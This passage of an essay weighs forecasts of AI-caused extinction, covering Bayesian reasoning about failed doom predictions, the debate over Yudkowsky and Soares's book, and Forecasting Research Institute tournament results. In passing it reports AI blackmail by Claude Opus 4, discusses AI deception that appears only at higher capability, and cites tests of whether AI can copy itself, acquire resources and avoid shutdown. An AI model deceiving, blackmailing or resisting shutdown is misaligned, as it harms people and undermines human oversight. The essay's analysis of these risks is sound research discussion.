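If the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues point out that the same correction lowers very high estimates.

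Take an argument that would make extinction 95% likely if it were sound. A reader who gives it a 10% chance of being sound, and extinction a 0.5% chance otherwise, gets

0.95 × 10% + 0.005 × 90% ≈ 10%

This reader has reached Hubinger's figure while thinking that the argument is probably wrong, but still needs evidence to justify giving it a 10% chance of being sound. Someone who gives extinction a 0.5% chance overall cannot consistently give more than about 0.53% to the soundness of an argument that would make it 95% likely. Raising that to 10% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 21, so the reader needs nearly as much evidence to outweigh the record as the table shows.

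If careful readers miss the fatal flaw in one false argument out of 100, then finding no flaw multiplies the odds that the prediction is true by at most 100. That could raise a credence of 0.5% to 33%, but it could raise 0.0025% only to about 0.25%. A miss rate of one in 100 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. People who start with a very low credence would need several independent arguments, or observations of the danger itself, to reach a substantial one.

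### Whether some communities reason better

One reply to Briggs on the Effective Altruism Forum says that people who have heard many convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong stop treating their own conviction as evidence. The commenter calls this reaction "epistemic learned helplessness" and thinks it is often wise. But taken too far, it becomes a rule that nobody should trust their own reasoning when people with superficially similar beliefs disagree. By that rule, the commenter says, you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now and a 31.1% chance that Christianity is the correct religion.

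The commenter argues that some communities reason better than others, and says that people who work on AI risk practise making calibrated forecasts, think for longer and encourage criticism. The commenter, who works in the field, expects that thinking about a question for long enough, discussing it with colleagues and inviting criticism of the conclusion will lead either to the truth or to an admission that the question is too hard.

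If this is right, it matters a lot. A community that falls for 3% of false doom arguments instead of 30% can treat its own conviction as evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by 30, enough to raise a probability of 0.5% above 10%. But the commenter is judging "from the inside" that the community is clearly better than most millenarians (people who expect the present world to end soon), and Miller's followers presumably thought well of their own reasoning too. The commenter also worries that the community's standards may slip, which members might be slow to notice.

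An outsider could look for alarming arguments that the community has examined and rejected. If there are none, the community probably accepts such arguments too easily. Researchers could also give its members, and similar people outside it, a mixture of sound arguments and arguments with planted errors, and count how many of the flawed ones each group accepts. They could check whether able outsiders come to agree with the community after studying its arguments for weeks, and score the community's forecasts on questions that have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried versions of these last two checks.

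### The dispute over the case for AI doom

People who can follow the technical argument may prefer to judge it themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask readers of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to do that. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. It would be silly to conclude that the truth lies in the middle just because writers could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens and hundreds in which it doesn't. The prediction is far too specific to come true unless something powerful is trying to bring it about.

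Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little control over what such an AI would aim for, and most of its possible aims would be bad for us.

The whale example is a good reason not to count imagined futures, but a weaker reason not to count failed predictions, because we can check those against what happened. Extinction can also look like a specific outcome, since an AI could harm people, ignore them or take power from them in many ways that leave some alive. To judge which outcomes are likely, a reader has to know what goals training tends to produce, which is a factual question about AI.

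In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers almost no evidence on that question. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that critics accuse their work of destroying the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like a child learning the values of a culture, which is fairly predictable.

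Barnett and colleagues complain mainly about testing, and call Yudkowsky and Soares's approach "more theology than science". Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour by today's AI is little evidence of friendly motives, because companies trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

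If friendly behaviour is equally probable whether or not the theory is true, millions of harmless conversations are not evidence for or against it. They therefore give someone who starts from the record of failed predictions no reason to give that record less weight.

The book's online appendix lists some bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues regard these as human failings, and therefore as evidence against alien motives. A commenter on their essay replies that a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. That seems right, so such incidents are some evidence of danger even if the motives behind them are human. But they are weak evidence, because people who expect AI to turn out fine also expect some bad behaviour along the way.

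Another commenter argues that some dangers cannot show up early, because an AI cannot carry out a deception it is not clever enough to devise. When researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics call the set-up artificial. It is fair to object to this response if the critics never say in advance which experiment would change their minds.

The two sides' disagreement about whether engineers can fix faults in AI is easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers will get only one try, since they can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft, and engineers can still find and fix faults. We should believe Yudkowsky and Soares less if fixes made at one level of ability keep working at the next, and more if those fixes keep failing.

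### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether capable outsiders would adopt the experts' view. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

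Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, next in teams that mixed the two, and finally after seeing what other teams had written. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant questions it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

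These median forecasts for 2100 come from Karger's interview and Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
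| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and other natural dangers, where millions of years of history supply a base rate, so the experts were not just more alarmed about everything. Their median was about eight times as high on AI, which has no such history.

The written explanations combined base rates with specific arguments. One team thought that killing nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Several teams stressed how hard it would be to kill that many people. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team compared people in remote places to raccoons, because an AI would have no reason to hunt down either. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or might destroy people's surroundings without aiming to kill them,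 for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

Participants also cited failed predictions, mostly that AI would arrive sooner than it did. One team said AI experts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". That was a reasonable argument in 2022 for expecting slow progress, but developments since then have weakened it.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less puzzling if they had been looking for support for what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others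 were.

The format may also be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled slow written exchanges and hasty notes, and one had wanted to set up calls. The same discussion gives reasons not to treat the experts as typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

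People who gave AI a high chance of causing disaster also tended to give high chances to nuclear weapons and pandemics. A general habit of alarm would explain this pattern, but so would a sound belief that modern societies are fragile. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are exceptions, less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios.

The estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for odds instead of percentages gave estimates about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought more about probabilities. But even a small fraction of that effect would matter here, because a starting credence of 0.5% is only 200 times as large as one of 0.0025%.

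### How far success on AI progress carries over

The journalist Dylan Matthews has changed his mind because of the community's record on other questions. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he worried in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that worry a mistake. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter that much, computer scientists and insurers would already be preparing for it.

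Matthews now trusts the people who took AI seriously in 2015 "much, much more". He singles out Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated how much the companies would earn. He chose these two knowing how well they had done, and he works for a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. When members of this community predict economic growth of 30% a year, he is still extremely sceptical, but he no longer dismisses them.

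The tournament offers a less selective test, because participants made their forecasts before anyone knew the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, which favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. On three other AI benchmarks, the factors were between 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four gives about 65, but the same rapid progress drove every result, so the true factor is probably much closer to 4.

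Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

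The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their worry about the long run. This counts against trusting people's forecasts of extinction just because their short-term forecasts were accurate. It doesn't quite test Matthews's view, because the accuracy scores covered bioweapons and energy as well as AI.

Like the scores for *AI 2027*, good forecasts of AI progress are evidence mainly about how soon AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone, not about whether it would. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.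 For the superforecasters, learning that such AI was certain to arrive would have had a Bayes factor of about 4.5, far short of the 22 needed to get from 0.5% to 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. In 2022, the tournament's experts gave 12% without assuming either pace of progress. The two panels differ, but several years of surprisingly fast progress do not seem to have made experts more worried about this outcome.

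### What evidence would move the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. They spent eight weeks on the question, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe here includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Half of those in the worried group who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

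The sceptics and the worried group hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that often followed when humans arrived among less intelligent species, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

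The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar includes for comparison, shows why the number of steps matters. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, 80% that there will be strong incentives to use it, 40% that it will be much harder to make safe than to make attractive, and 65% that it will then seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about 14%. A sceptic could halve each number without finding any step absurd, and would get less than 1%.

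Both groups said they would change their minds if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That is a Bayes factor of about 10, and they would need further evidence with a factor of 11 to reach 10%. If the testers found no such abilities by 2030, the worried group would become less worried. But the institute expected the answer to even one of the best of these questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.
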